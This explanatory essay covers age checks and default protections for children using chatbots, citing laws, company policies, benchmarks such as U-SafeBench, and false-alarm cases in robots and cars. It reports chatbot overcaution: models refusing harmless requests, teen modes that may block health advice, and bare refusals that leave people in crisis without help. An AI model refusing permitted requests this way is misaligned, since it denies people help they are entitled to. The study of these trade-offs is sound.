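New York's chatbot law will make lying about age less useful from 1 January 2027. OpenAI says its age prediction can take two weeks, and during that time a new user's claim to be an adult won't lift the protection on the features the law covers.

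## Chatbots: protections given to every user

A company that can't tell which of its users are children can protect all of them as if they were. Two privacy laws, one in the UK and one in California, explicitly offer this option. It works well for settings like location tracking, which most adults can leave off with little inconvenience, but less well for questions about dieting, where an answer that suits a healthy adult may harm a ten-year-old or someone with an eating disorder.

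### Estimate age or protect everyone

The UK's Children's Code sets standards for handling personal data in online services that children are likely to use. *Age appropriate application*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), explains the code's third standard. A service can either establish its users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the code to everyone. If its age check isn't good enough, it can also reduce the risks, for example by collecting less data.

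A service can protect everyone and still use what it knows about its users, and the regulator says it needn't treat adults like children. If a user claims to be 12, the service can show a privacy notice written for that age and offer the other versions as well. The stated age doesn't affect whether the user gets the basic protections, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 30 would still have them but would see a notice that is harder to read.

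California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act similarly requires a business to estimate the ages of child users with reasonable certainty or "apply the privacy and data protections afforded to children to all consumers". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect, and a district court twice blocked the entire act. In March 2026, a federal appeals court lifted the block on this requirement.

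In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the option to protect everyone. The district court had assumed that businesses would have to collect private information to estimate ages, and would then limit what people could see. The appeals judges replied that the age-estimation clause doesn't mention restricting content, and that a business can skip estimating ages and publish what it likes if it gives all users the privacy protections. The judges distinguished the clause from a Texas law that made visitors to adult websites prove their age before entering.

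In a preliminary ruling, the judges found that NetChoice hadn't shown enough to block the clause, and sent the case back to the district court. They left open whether the clause regulates speech indirectly. They also suggested that the district court consider how the option to protect everyone affects any burden on speech.

A business that chose this option would need to extend fairly few protections. The law firm DLA Piper lists the requirements that no injunction currently blocks. They include high-privacy default settings, no collection of precise location by default in most cases, and an obvious signal when a parent or anyone else is monitoring the user. The business would also need privacy terms that children can understand and simple tools for reporting concerns. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

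Other parts of the act remain blocked, according to *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a summary by another law firm, Cooley. One would ban uses of a child's data that are "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. Others would allow certain uses only in the "best interests of children". The appeals judges considered these terms too vague. California wanted to borrow the "best interests" standard from family law, but a family court applies it to one child whose circumstances it knows. A business would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service, which it doesn't have to do to turn off location tracking by default.

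Both laws cover data and privacy and leave most of what a chatbot says to other rules. For example, a chatbot could keep every user's location private and still give a 12-year-old a dangerous diet plan.

### California's chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is a law on "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for customer service and some bots in video games. Some of its duties apply to all users, and others only to users the operator knows are minors.

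| Duty | Who it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human | Everyone |
| Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Everyone |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Everyone |
| Say that the chatbot is AI, even if this is obvious | Known minors |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Known minors |
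| Take reasonable measures against producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors |

The first three duties protect a 15-year-old whom the operator believes to be an adult, but the last three don't. The act doesn't require the operator to find out users' ages. Extending the break reminder to everyone would have been easy, since an adult who has been chatting for three hours loses only a few seconds reading it.

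The operator has to make crisis referrals for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but this protection still depends on its software recognising those messages. If someone writes "nobody will have to worry about me after Friday" and the software misses the meaning, they may get no referral.

From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That count won't include people who needed a referral and didn't get one, so a fall could mean that fewer users were in crisis or that the software was missing more of them.

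California added further protections for children in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

### Which protections adults can share

A protection is easy to give to everyone if it places little burden on the people who don't need it (*C* is small, in the earlier notation). No adult benefits when a chatbot encourages them to hurt themselves, so *C* is roughly zero for a rule against such encouragement. Applying that rule to everyone is then better than sorting children from adults, even if few users are children.

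| Safeguard | What an adult who doesn't need it loses | What the chatbot must recognise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing that it is AI | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Reminding users to take breaks | A few seconds | The length of the session |
| Not encouraging self-harm | Nothing | The subject |
| Referring users to crisis services | A few lines of reading | Signs of a crisis |
| Refusing sexual role-play | Legal entertainment | The subject, plus age if adults are exempt |
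| Withholding dangerous drug doses | Information that a carer may need | The subject, plus the user's situation if some are exempt |

The last two safeguards can also cover everyone, but adults then lose something they may reasonably want, as the next section discusses. Sometimes a chatbot can give a warning instead of refusing, which takes less away from users. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well language models answer people seeking information, uses a scoring rule that counts a response as safe only if it suits all vulnerable groups, including children, elderly people, people with mental illness and people in financial difficulty. Under this rule, a response about leveraged trading, which means investing borrowed money, fails if it doesn't mention that such trading is unsuitable for people who can't afford losses. One sentence can meet that requirement, and a wealthy investor still gets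 the information.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both combine protections for everyone with changes for minors. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids encouraging self-harm, whoever the user is. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk and never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. Companies that build products on Claude can't switch off either protection.

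The two documents differ more in how they treat users who may be minors. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support offline. These principles apply to an age group, so a teenager benefits fully only if identified as a teenager.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, acknowledges that Claude may encounter minors despite the company's adults-only rule, for example through another company's app. It tells Claude to adjust its answers if explicit or implicit signs suggest that the user is a minor, but not to assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence. Claude can therefore respond to signs that a user is a minor in the same conversation, without waiting for a decision about the user's account.

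The warning about inconclusive evidence protects adults from being treated like children, but it may set the threshold too high for the most serious risks. The earlier calculation showed that even a 5% chance that the user is a minor can justify protection, and most people would call evidence that weak inconclusive. A model could use a low threshold for refusing sexual role-play and a much higher one for simplifying its vocabulary.

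### The same answer for different people

Safety tests usually judge a chatbot's answer without considering who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters for advice on health and money. They wrote 48 questions based on Reddit posts, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. None included personal details. They then put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time.

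People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented the users. For each topic, they described people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, debt, illness and social support. Highly vulnerable users had several problems that could make each other worse. For instance, advice to invest spare cash might suit someone with a secure salary but leave someone with unstable work and no savings unable to pay the rent.

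Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with the user's profile. The table gives the approximate scores.

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | 5 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
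| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 is "safe" and 3 is "somewhat unsafe". A test that didn't account for who the user is would therefore slightly underestimate safety for the least vulnerable people and greatly overestimate it for the most vulnerable. The *design person* for such a test is someone with average resources and few serious problems.

Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether users could close the gap by revealing more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile.

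The remaining gap probably isn't due to users leaving out the wrong facts. For each topic, 100 regular chatbot users ranked the facts they would be likely to mention, and ten professionals ranked the facts an adviser would need to know. The two groups' lists of five had an average of 4.5 facts in common on health topics and 3.75 on financial topics. Adding facts in the professionals' order was not significantly better than adding them in the users' order. However, people may reveal less in a real conversation than they say they would in a survey.

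Two other explanations are more plausible. Each profile contained 14 facts, so even when a question included five, the judge could see nine that the chatbot could not. The chatbot may also not have adjusted its advice enough to the facts it was given.

A third possible explanation is the scoring. When the judge saw a profile, its instructions allowed it to score a highly vulnerable user's answer one point lower than the ordinary rules would, and a less vulnerable user's answer one point higher. The instructions could therefore account for up to half of the original two-point drop, and for all of the gap that remained after disclosure.

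Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts. They argue that the judge's reliability is given some support by the pattern, which appeared in all three models and in both health and finance. But the same judge used the same instructions each time, so a bias in the judge or the instructions would also have appeared in all of these results. The study is decent evidence that the safety of advice depends on who receives it, though it only weakly supports any estimate of how much.

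*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used real conversations from four countries in the Global South, also found that context affects safety scores. In one case, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease, contrary to medical guidelines. An age check that correctly identified the user as an adult would not have protected the infant.

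### When the model knows who is asking

In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models the user's profile directly. Their benchmark, U-SafeBench, contains 1,507 requests that could harm the person making them, though not most people. One example is a question about how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous. The answer is useful safety information for most people, but it could endanger someone who is depressed and suicidal. In other requests, a pregnant user asks an AI shopping agent to buy alcohol.

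The 18 models refused only 18.6% of these requests on average, even though they had the profile. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. The models did worst on risks to physical health, where they refused 10.3%.

The benchmark also includes 429 requests of the same kind from people they wouldn't harm, such as a healthy adult. A model that ignored the profile would refuse about the same share of each set, so comparing the two refusal rates roughly indicates whether the profile made a difference.

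| Model | Refused when harmful to this user | Refused when harmless to this user | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% | 33.3 |
| Average of all 18 | 18.6% | 18.4% | 0.2 |

On average, the models treated the two groups almost the same. The comparison is approximate because the smaller set may contain a different mix of questions and shopping requests. A different mix could greatly affect the comparison, since the models refused 43.1% of the harmful questions but only 9.9% of the harmful requests to agents.

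In and colleagues improved the results by having the model first list what it should avoid doing for this user, then answer using that list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals rose to 83.5% of harmful requests and fell to 25.4% of harmless ones. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose much less, from 21.3% to 28.0%, so a correct label helps only if the model can use it.

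These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The benchmark also counts only refusals as safe. If a model explained the danger of zolpidem to a depressed user and urged them to call a crisis line, the benchmark would probably count this answer as a failure, though it might be better than a bare refusal.

### Answers that suit a child

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (May 2026), Arif, Borah and Mihalcea tested how 13 models answered questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Their benchmark separates harmful content from other problems with an answer. They wrote 500 questions, such as "How are babies made?", and asked each in three versions. One gave no sign that the user was a child, another hinted at it by mentioning a parent or school, and the third told the model that the user was a child aged 7 to 11.

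A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including content safety (avoiding harmful, explicit or misleading material) and developmental fit (using concrete language that a child of that age could understand). This table compares five models' scores with no sign of age and with the age stated.

| Model | Content safety, no sign of age | Content safety, age stated | Developmental fit, no sign of age | Developmental fit, age stated |
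| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.98 | 4.83 | 2.33 | 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.87 | 4.76 | 2.65 | 4.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.86 | 4.87 | 2.26 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 4.16 | 4.98 | 2.31 | 4.98 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.65 | 4.02 | 2.27 | 3.97 |

Stating the user's age improved both content safety and developmental fit, but fit improved far more. For GPT-5 Mini, content safety rose by 0.85 points and fit by 2.55. Much of the improvement therefore came from explanations better suited to a child, although stating the age also removed some unsuitable content. The low fit scores when the age wasn't stated are unsurprising, because a model usually writes for an adult unless something indicates the user's age.

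These results partly support applying a chatbot's content limits to everyone and tailoring its advice to the person. The models' ordinary content limits gave children some protection even when the user wasn't labelled as a child. In longer conversations, where a simulated child kept asking follow-up questions, harmful content didn't generally increase, but answers often got worse, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support.

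But the content limits did not protect everyone equally. Arif and colleagues translated the questions that gave no sign of the user's age into three other languages. Llama 3.2-3B's content safety score fell from 3.65 in English to 1.51 in Urdu, while Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed, from 3.87 to 3.85. A company that tested only in English could believe its limits protected every user when Urdu speakers were getting much less protection.

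A company could also give every user answers that suit a nine-year-old, but adults would often get less detail than they wanted. Arif and colleagues trained a small model, KIDLlama, to give answers suitable for children. When nothing indicated the user's age, it scored 4.92 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.81 for the model it was based on. The benchmark doesn't measure the loss of detail for adults.

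KIDLlama's score may be somewhat inflated, because the judge that graded the model also helped train it. But three people compared its answers with those of Qwen 3.6-27B, the strongest of the 13 models, and preferred KIDLlama's in 53, 56 and 53 of 90 cases.

Good advice differs even among children of the same age. "Talk to your parents" is sensible for most nine-year-olds but dangerous for one whose parent is hurting them. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a family member might be causing harm. About a quarter recommended a parent or relative without making sure that person was safe, and only 30.8% explicitly recommended an adult who wasn't involved.

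A chatbot can suggest that a child talk to a safe adult at home and also name someone outside the home, such as a teacher or school nurse. KIDLlama did this in all 16 of the answers researchers checked, while the model it was based on never did. The chatbot can give this advice to every child without working out which ones are being abused, and a child with supportive parents loses nothing from the extra suggestion.

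### Asking before advising

When the best advice depends on the person, a chatbot can ask for the information it needs. For example, it can ask everyone who wants a fasting plan whether they have a health condition or have ever had an eating disorder. It doesn't need to label users before asking, though it can then label them based on their answers.

In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), most of the child-safety experts who evaluated chatbot responses wanted chatbots to gather context before giving advice, rather than rely on assumptions. They said that no single response suits all young people in vulnerable situations.

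Users seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies at Google in which 163 people used chatbots for their own health questions. Participants valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. The questions can also bring out details that a person wouldn't have known to mention. However, participants' approval doesn't show that the questions make the advice safer.

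Asking can even make some mistakes more dangerous. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose chatbot asked clarifying questions needed fewer revisions later, which suggests the answers suited them better. They also spent less time checking the answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones unchanged. If a chatbot asks about health problems and a user mentions kidney disease, the user may reasonably assume that it took the disease into account when suggesting a painkiller, even if it didn't.

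None of these studies measured whether asking prevents harm. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave the models the facts directly. Kempermann and colleagues found that a few extra facts raised the safety score by almost a point for the most vulnerable users, and In and colleagues found that most models made little use of a profile. Asking probably helps, but only when the user answers truthfully and the model changes its advice.

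Suppose 100 people with a history of eating disorders request a fasting plan, and 60 of them mention that history when asked. If the chatbot acts on what they say 83.5% of the time, the best rate in U-SafeBench, it protects about 50 people. The other 50 get the same answer as people who report no problem. If that answer includes safe limits and a warning, they still have some protection. If the chatbot instead treats "no" or silence as permission to give an extreme plan, it is using *release on evidence* with very weak evidence.

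A chatbot that asks too many questions will annoy people. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample instructions for limiting them. The instructions tell a model to answer clearly safe requests and refuse clearly harmful ones without asking a question. It should ask one targeted question only when the user's intent is unclear and their answer could change which response is safe.

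The paper's main result is that such instructions have more effect on a model's general readiness to refuse than on its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on them. A model that can't tell when the user's situation matters will also struggle to tell when to ask about it.

A teenager who wants the adult answer also has a reason to lie when asked their age. Questions about medicines or allergies are more promising, since most people who want useful advice have little reason to hide the truth.

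A chatbot should also provide some protections before the user answers any questions. If someone writes that they have just taken too many tablets, the chatbot should tell them to call emergency services before it asks their age, which tablets they took or how many.

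## What cautious defaults cost and when they cause harm

A chatbot that gives emergency advice before asking any questions will sometimes give it to people who don't need it, but they lose only a few seconds reading it. Other cautious defaults are more disruptive. A robot arm stands idle, a car brakes on an empty motorway, or an adult has to photograph a passport to get back features they had last week. People may also switch off a protection that annoys them, and some cautious actions injure the person they were meant to protect.

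### Idle robots

Bajrami and colleagues measured a 9% productivity gain from changing the size of the protective field in two factory cells. They also cite a laboratory system that resized its safety zones continuously and cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. The laboratory robot had idealised information about where people were, so the gain in a factory is likely to be smaller.

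Both figures compare one protective design with another, so they show how much output a factory might recover while still protecting everyone, but not the whole cost of caution.

Factories are sometimes reluctant to change a robot's safety design, even when caution limits what the robot can do. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% of respondents said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use new data to reassess a robot cell that was already running. The researchers couldn't recruit any test customers beyond their two partners, and even those two were reluctant to change a safety design that had passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

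Slowing the arm instead of stopping it is often the simplest way to reduce lost work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that solders cables to motors. It stops if anything enters its workspace, but only slows to 70% of normal speed if something enters a surrounding strip 0.3 to 0.6 m wide. If workers spend ten minutes of every hour in that strip, the robot loses three minutes of work instead of the ten it would lose by stopping. The system doesn't have to recognise people, only detect occupied space, but it uses a neural network to do so, and its developers call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

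### Braking for nothing

Drivers have sent regulators thousands of complaints about cars that brake with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Teslas that slowed suddenly while using adaptive cruise control or the company's more advanced driver assistance. Honda's cases involve automatic emergency braking, and by April 2024 NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, 31 of them alleging a crash. The totals in this table also include reports the manufacturers received.

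| Vehicles investigated | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |

The second row's vehicle and report figures come from Carrier Management (2024), which calls all 2,876 reports consumer complaints, though that number is probably the combined total. The third row comes from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*. The crashes may be related to the braking, but investigators had not established the cause.

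The Teslas drew about 37 reports per 1,000 vehicles and the Hondas only one or two, yet all the reported crashes involved Hondas. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Publicity also affects how many people complain. NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around recalls and news stories.

In a typical report, a Tesla lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds at highway speed. That ranges from gentle slowing, at about 1.5 m/s², to nearly 9 m/s², close to the hardest braking a car can manage. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said it had not concluded that there was no defect. The result is less reassuring for robotaxis, which have no driver to press the accelerator.

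Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The decline suggests that the cars brake less often for shadows, but it doesn't show whether they also react later to real obstacles. A company that judges its fix by complaints alone could therefore weaken the protection without noticing.

Regulators can test for unnecessary braking as well as failure to brake. The US standard for emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), requires cars to avoid other vehicles and pedestrians in track tests. It also includes two tests for false activation, without which a car that braked for everything could pass.

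On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major manufacturers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency asks for data on needless braking and its risks. But the test results it cites show the opposite problem, with 2025 models still struggling to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Manufacturers could reduce those collisions by making cars brake on weaker evidence, but this would cause more needless braking unless the sensors also improved.

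### Refusals and adults in teen mode

A chatbot's false alarm is usually a refusal. In the U-SafeBench tests described in the previous section, 18 models from 2024 or earlier refused an average of 18.4% of sensitive requests from people the answer wouldn't have harmed. Suppose five in every 100 sensitive requests come from someone the answer could harm. The average model would refuse about one of those five and 17 of the other 95. The best model, when told to list the risks to the user first, would refuse four of the five and 24 of the 95. Refusals are presumably much rarer for everyday questions.

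Age prediction also causes false alarms by treating some adults as teenagers. TechRadar reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers ended up in ChatGPT's teen mode, but gives no count. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics may all contribute. In the earlier worked example, 45 of the 133 users labelled "under 18" are adults, so adults would make up about a third of the people in the teen version.

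TechRadar reports that many of these adults object more to handing over additional personal details than to the extra step. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI accepts a live selfie or a government document in most countries, but users in Italy may need both. The document must show the user's full name, date of birth and photograph, but they can cover its number.

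Verification is also the only way to opt out of OpenAI's age prediction, so users who object to software analyzing their conversations for signs of age must give Persona an image of their face or an identity document.

OpenAI could make the check less intrusive by collecting less information. TechRadar reports that Persona returns only a yes or no, but according to OpenAI's help page, Persona sends a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI can use a 17-year-old's date of birth to change their account when they turn 18. For an adult, confirmation that they are over 18 would be enough.

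Teenagers whom the system labels correctly may also lose access to health advice. The teen version limits sexual role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Those limits don't rule out health advice, but a crude filter might block anything about sex or eating. A 16-year-old could then get no answer when asking how to help a friend who makes herself sick after meals, or where to get emergency contraception.

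The help page gives no figures for such mistakes. The fall in medical referrals in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests is only weak evidence that they happen. A company can check by testing the teen version on health questions it should answer and reporting how many it refuses.

### Guards that workers switch off

Workers often disable guards that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals. Respondents estimated that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2% of machines. On 17.2% of machines the bypass is temporary, for particular tasks, and on 10% it is permanent. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also endangers people who don't know about it.

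These estimates come from volunteers, many of whom may have answered because they already worried about the problem. The estimates are still plausible, since a 2006 German study found that workers had bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines.

Some safeguards fared much better than others.

| Safeguard | Respondents who said workers bypass it frequently or permanently |
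| --- | --- |
| Movable guard, such as a door that stops the machine when opened | 45.4% |
| Fixed guard, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| Protective device, such as a light barrier | 14.9% |

Physical guards such as doors and protective devices such as light barriers all protect everyone without identifying anyone, so that can't be why workers disable them. DGUV says people generally find protective devices less of a hindrance than guards. A light barrier leaves the machine visible, while a closed door may hide the part that has jammed.

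The tasks that respondents named support this explanation. They most often mentioned fault-finding (63.3%), setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%), which tend to require watching the machine move. If the machine runs only with its door closed, the worker has a strong reason to bypass the door switch. The manufacturer can remove that reason by adding a safe mode for the task, such as one that moves the machine slowly while the worker holds down a button. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* treats a machine that gives workers a strong incentive to bypass its guards as unsafe, and it offers a web tool for measuring that incentive.

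Management also matters. Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. In companies that tolerated bypassing, workers bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and respondents were twice as likely to report an accident. Badly designed machines could explain part of these differences, by making both workers and managers give up on the guards. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to disabled safeguards and cites the same survey as its source. But respondents reported whether an accident had ever happened, not how many had, so that total must depend on other data.

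A weaker safeguard can prevent more accidents than a strict one if workers are less likely to disable it. Suppose a strict guard would prevent all of 100 accidents, but workers have permanently disabled it on a tenth of the machines. If the accidents are spread evenly across the machines, the guard prevents 90. A less intrusive guard that stops 95% of accidents would prevent 95 if everyone left it on.

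When DGUV asked what would help most, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, including cameras that distinguish people from machinery. These would cut needless stops, but protection would then depend on the system recognizing people.

Designers also weaken safeguards that cause too many false alarms, as Uber did when it added the one-second braking delay involved in the Tempe crash. Chatbot users can avoid safeguards even more easily by switching to a service with fewer restrictions, which removes all of the original service's protections at once.

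### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, an empty, driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
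| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane against the signal; the car predicts that she will be clear in time and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
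| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The robotaxi was right to brake on the default assumption that a vulnerable person might be there, but it did so too late. It could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. When it did react, it no longer had a steady label for her and braked because it had detected occupied space.

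The robotaxi pulled over because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic may be sensible. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors identified by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and registered its own position incorrectly.

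A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped after about 20 feet only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, it doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. He recommends that a car stay where it is after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it.

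The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second after its first stop before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, or about three seconds after that stop, and could see that the car had hit someone. Waiting a little longer would probably have given them time to keep the car still. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because they might pull over "instead of remaining stationary", as NHTSA quotes the company.

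Waiting can also cause problems. San Francisco had complained about Cruise cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to move cars out of the way quickly. He relies on partly redacted reports and advises reading them as the most favourable account Cruise could give.

### Stopping or refusing at the wrong time

Staying still can also injure someone. If the chess robot in Moscow had frozen when it detected a problem, it would have kept hold of the boy's finger. Designers therefore have to check each cautious action against the situations in which the machine might take it.

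| Cautious action | Usually safe when | May cause harm when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A robot arm stops | Nobody is touching it | It is pressing a hand against a table |
| A car stays where it is | Traffic can get past | It is blocking an ambulance |
| A car pulls over | It knows where everyone is | Someone is underneath it |
| A chatbot refuses | The user can do without the answer | The user needs help immediately |

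Suppose someone tells a chatbot they have swallowed a packet of tablets and asks whether the dose is fatal. If the chatbot replies only that it can't discuss the subject, it avoids giving dangerous information but leaves the person without help, and they may not write again.

Two sets of tests described earlier suggest that chatbots often fail to offer help. ChatGPT for Teens named a hotline in only 23% of its replies to prompts that reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, and the models that Arif and colleagues tested gave a simulated child more generic refusals in longer conversations. Neither study followed real people in a crisis, so neither shows how often a refusal leads to injury.

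A company can reduce the risk without identifying the user by making sure its chatbot never responds to messages about self-harm or overdose with only a refusal. The chatbot can withhold the dose, tell the person to call emergency services or a poison line, and keep talking with them.

Drastic protective measures need stronger evidence than mild ones. In 2025, OpenAI said that its measures for under-18s might include contacting law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress. Police could save a teenager who has taken an overdose, but they could also terrify one who was writing a story, or turn up at the home of an adult the system had mistaken for a child.

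### Deciding when to lift a protection

The Cruise car protected the woman from further injury while it stood still, but it moved again because its software had misclassified the impact. A chatbot that unlocks adult features also removes a protection based on a judgment that could be wrong. In both cases, the designer has to decide how much evidence the system needs before it removes the protection.

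A selfie reveals less than an identity document, but it gives only an estimate of age, which is least useful for people close to 18. A document gives an exact date of birth, but it also reveals a name and may belong to someone else. Persona checks that the document belongs to the user by comparing its photograph with a selfie, so the more reliable check collects both.

The design also determines how many people have to prove their age. In the example with 900 adults and 100 teenagers, a *fallback default* restricts 45 adults by mistake, and only they need a check. With *release on evidence*, all 900 adults need one if they want the adult features. If no teenager can pass the check, the additional 855 checks protect the 12 teenagers the sorter would have missed, or about 71 checks per teenager. The ratio is the same as before, but an adult who passes now has to complete one check instead of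 facing a lasting restriction. Adults who refuse the check remain restricted.

Some exemptions from cautious defaults last too long. Because OpenAI stops age prediction after verification, a child who shares a verified parent's login gets the adult version indefinitely. Asking for verification again every year would limit this but require more checks. OpenAI could also continue prediction after verification and ask for a new selfie only when the account's use changes sharply, but users who verified to avoid prediction would object.

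Protections can also end too abruptly. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that teen protections switch off by default when an account moves to the adult version. A user in crisis would be no safer on their eighteenth birthday than the day before. The company could ask whether they want to keep some of the protections, which would respect their new freedom without removing everything overnight.

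When a user fails to prove their age, ChatGPT leaves the account active and may keep the teen protections on, which is *fail-safe*. But an adult who fails needs another way to prove their age. OpenAI lets people without a camera use a document instead. It also acknowledges a temporary fault in its mobile apps that shows the "Verify age" option to users whose accounts aren't eligible, so some people may try to verify their age when they can't.

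### Adult freedom and child protection

Adults can argue that they have done nothing to justify losing access to lawful conversation, and that making them prove their age puts the burden on the wrong person. The burden is heaviest for those with the best reasons to stay anonymous. A woman planning to leave a violent husband, or a gay man in a country that would imprison him, may sensibly refuse to show a company their face or passport. Even if the company promises to delete the image within a week, someone could steal it before then. Adults without valid documents may have no way to prove their age at all. OpenAI says it wants to "treat adults like adults", and requiring identity documents from them falls short of that.

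Advocates for children can reply that a 13-year-old can't properly judge or consent to these risks, and that some of the injuries are permanent. An adult restricted by mistake usually loses some features until they pass a check. The adult also notices the mistake and complains, while a child given the adult version may be glad to have it. A company that listens mainly to complaints will therefore keep loosening its safeguards. It also profits from offering one product to adults and children, so it should pay to protect the children.

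The point about complaints is a strong reason to leave protections on when the company doesn't know someone's age. It doesn't justify collecting more information than an age check needs, or requiring a check for ordinary advice. The woman planning to leave her husband shouldn't have to prove her age to learn how to leave safely, because the same advice suits a frightened 16-year-old. If companies demand proof only for features such as sexual role-play, and learn only whether the user is over 18, most of the adults' objections become much weaker.

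Some adults would still have to choose between their privacy and a feature they are entitled to use. A company can estimate how many by counting the people who start the age check and abandon it, though some of them will be teenagers.

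## Testing whether protection depends on the label

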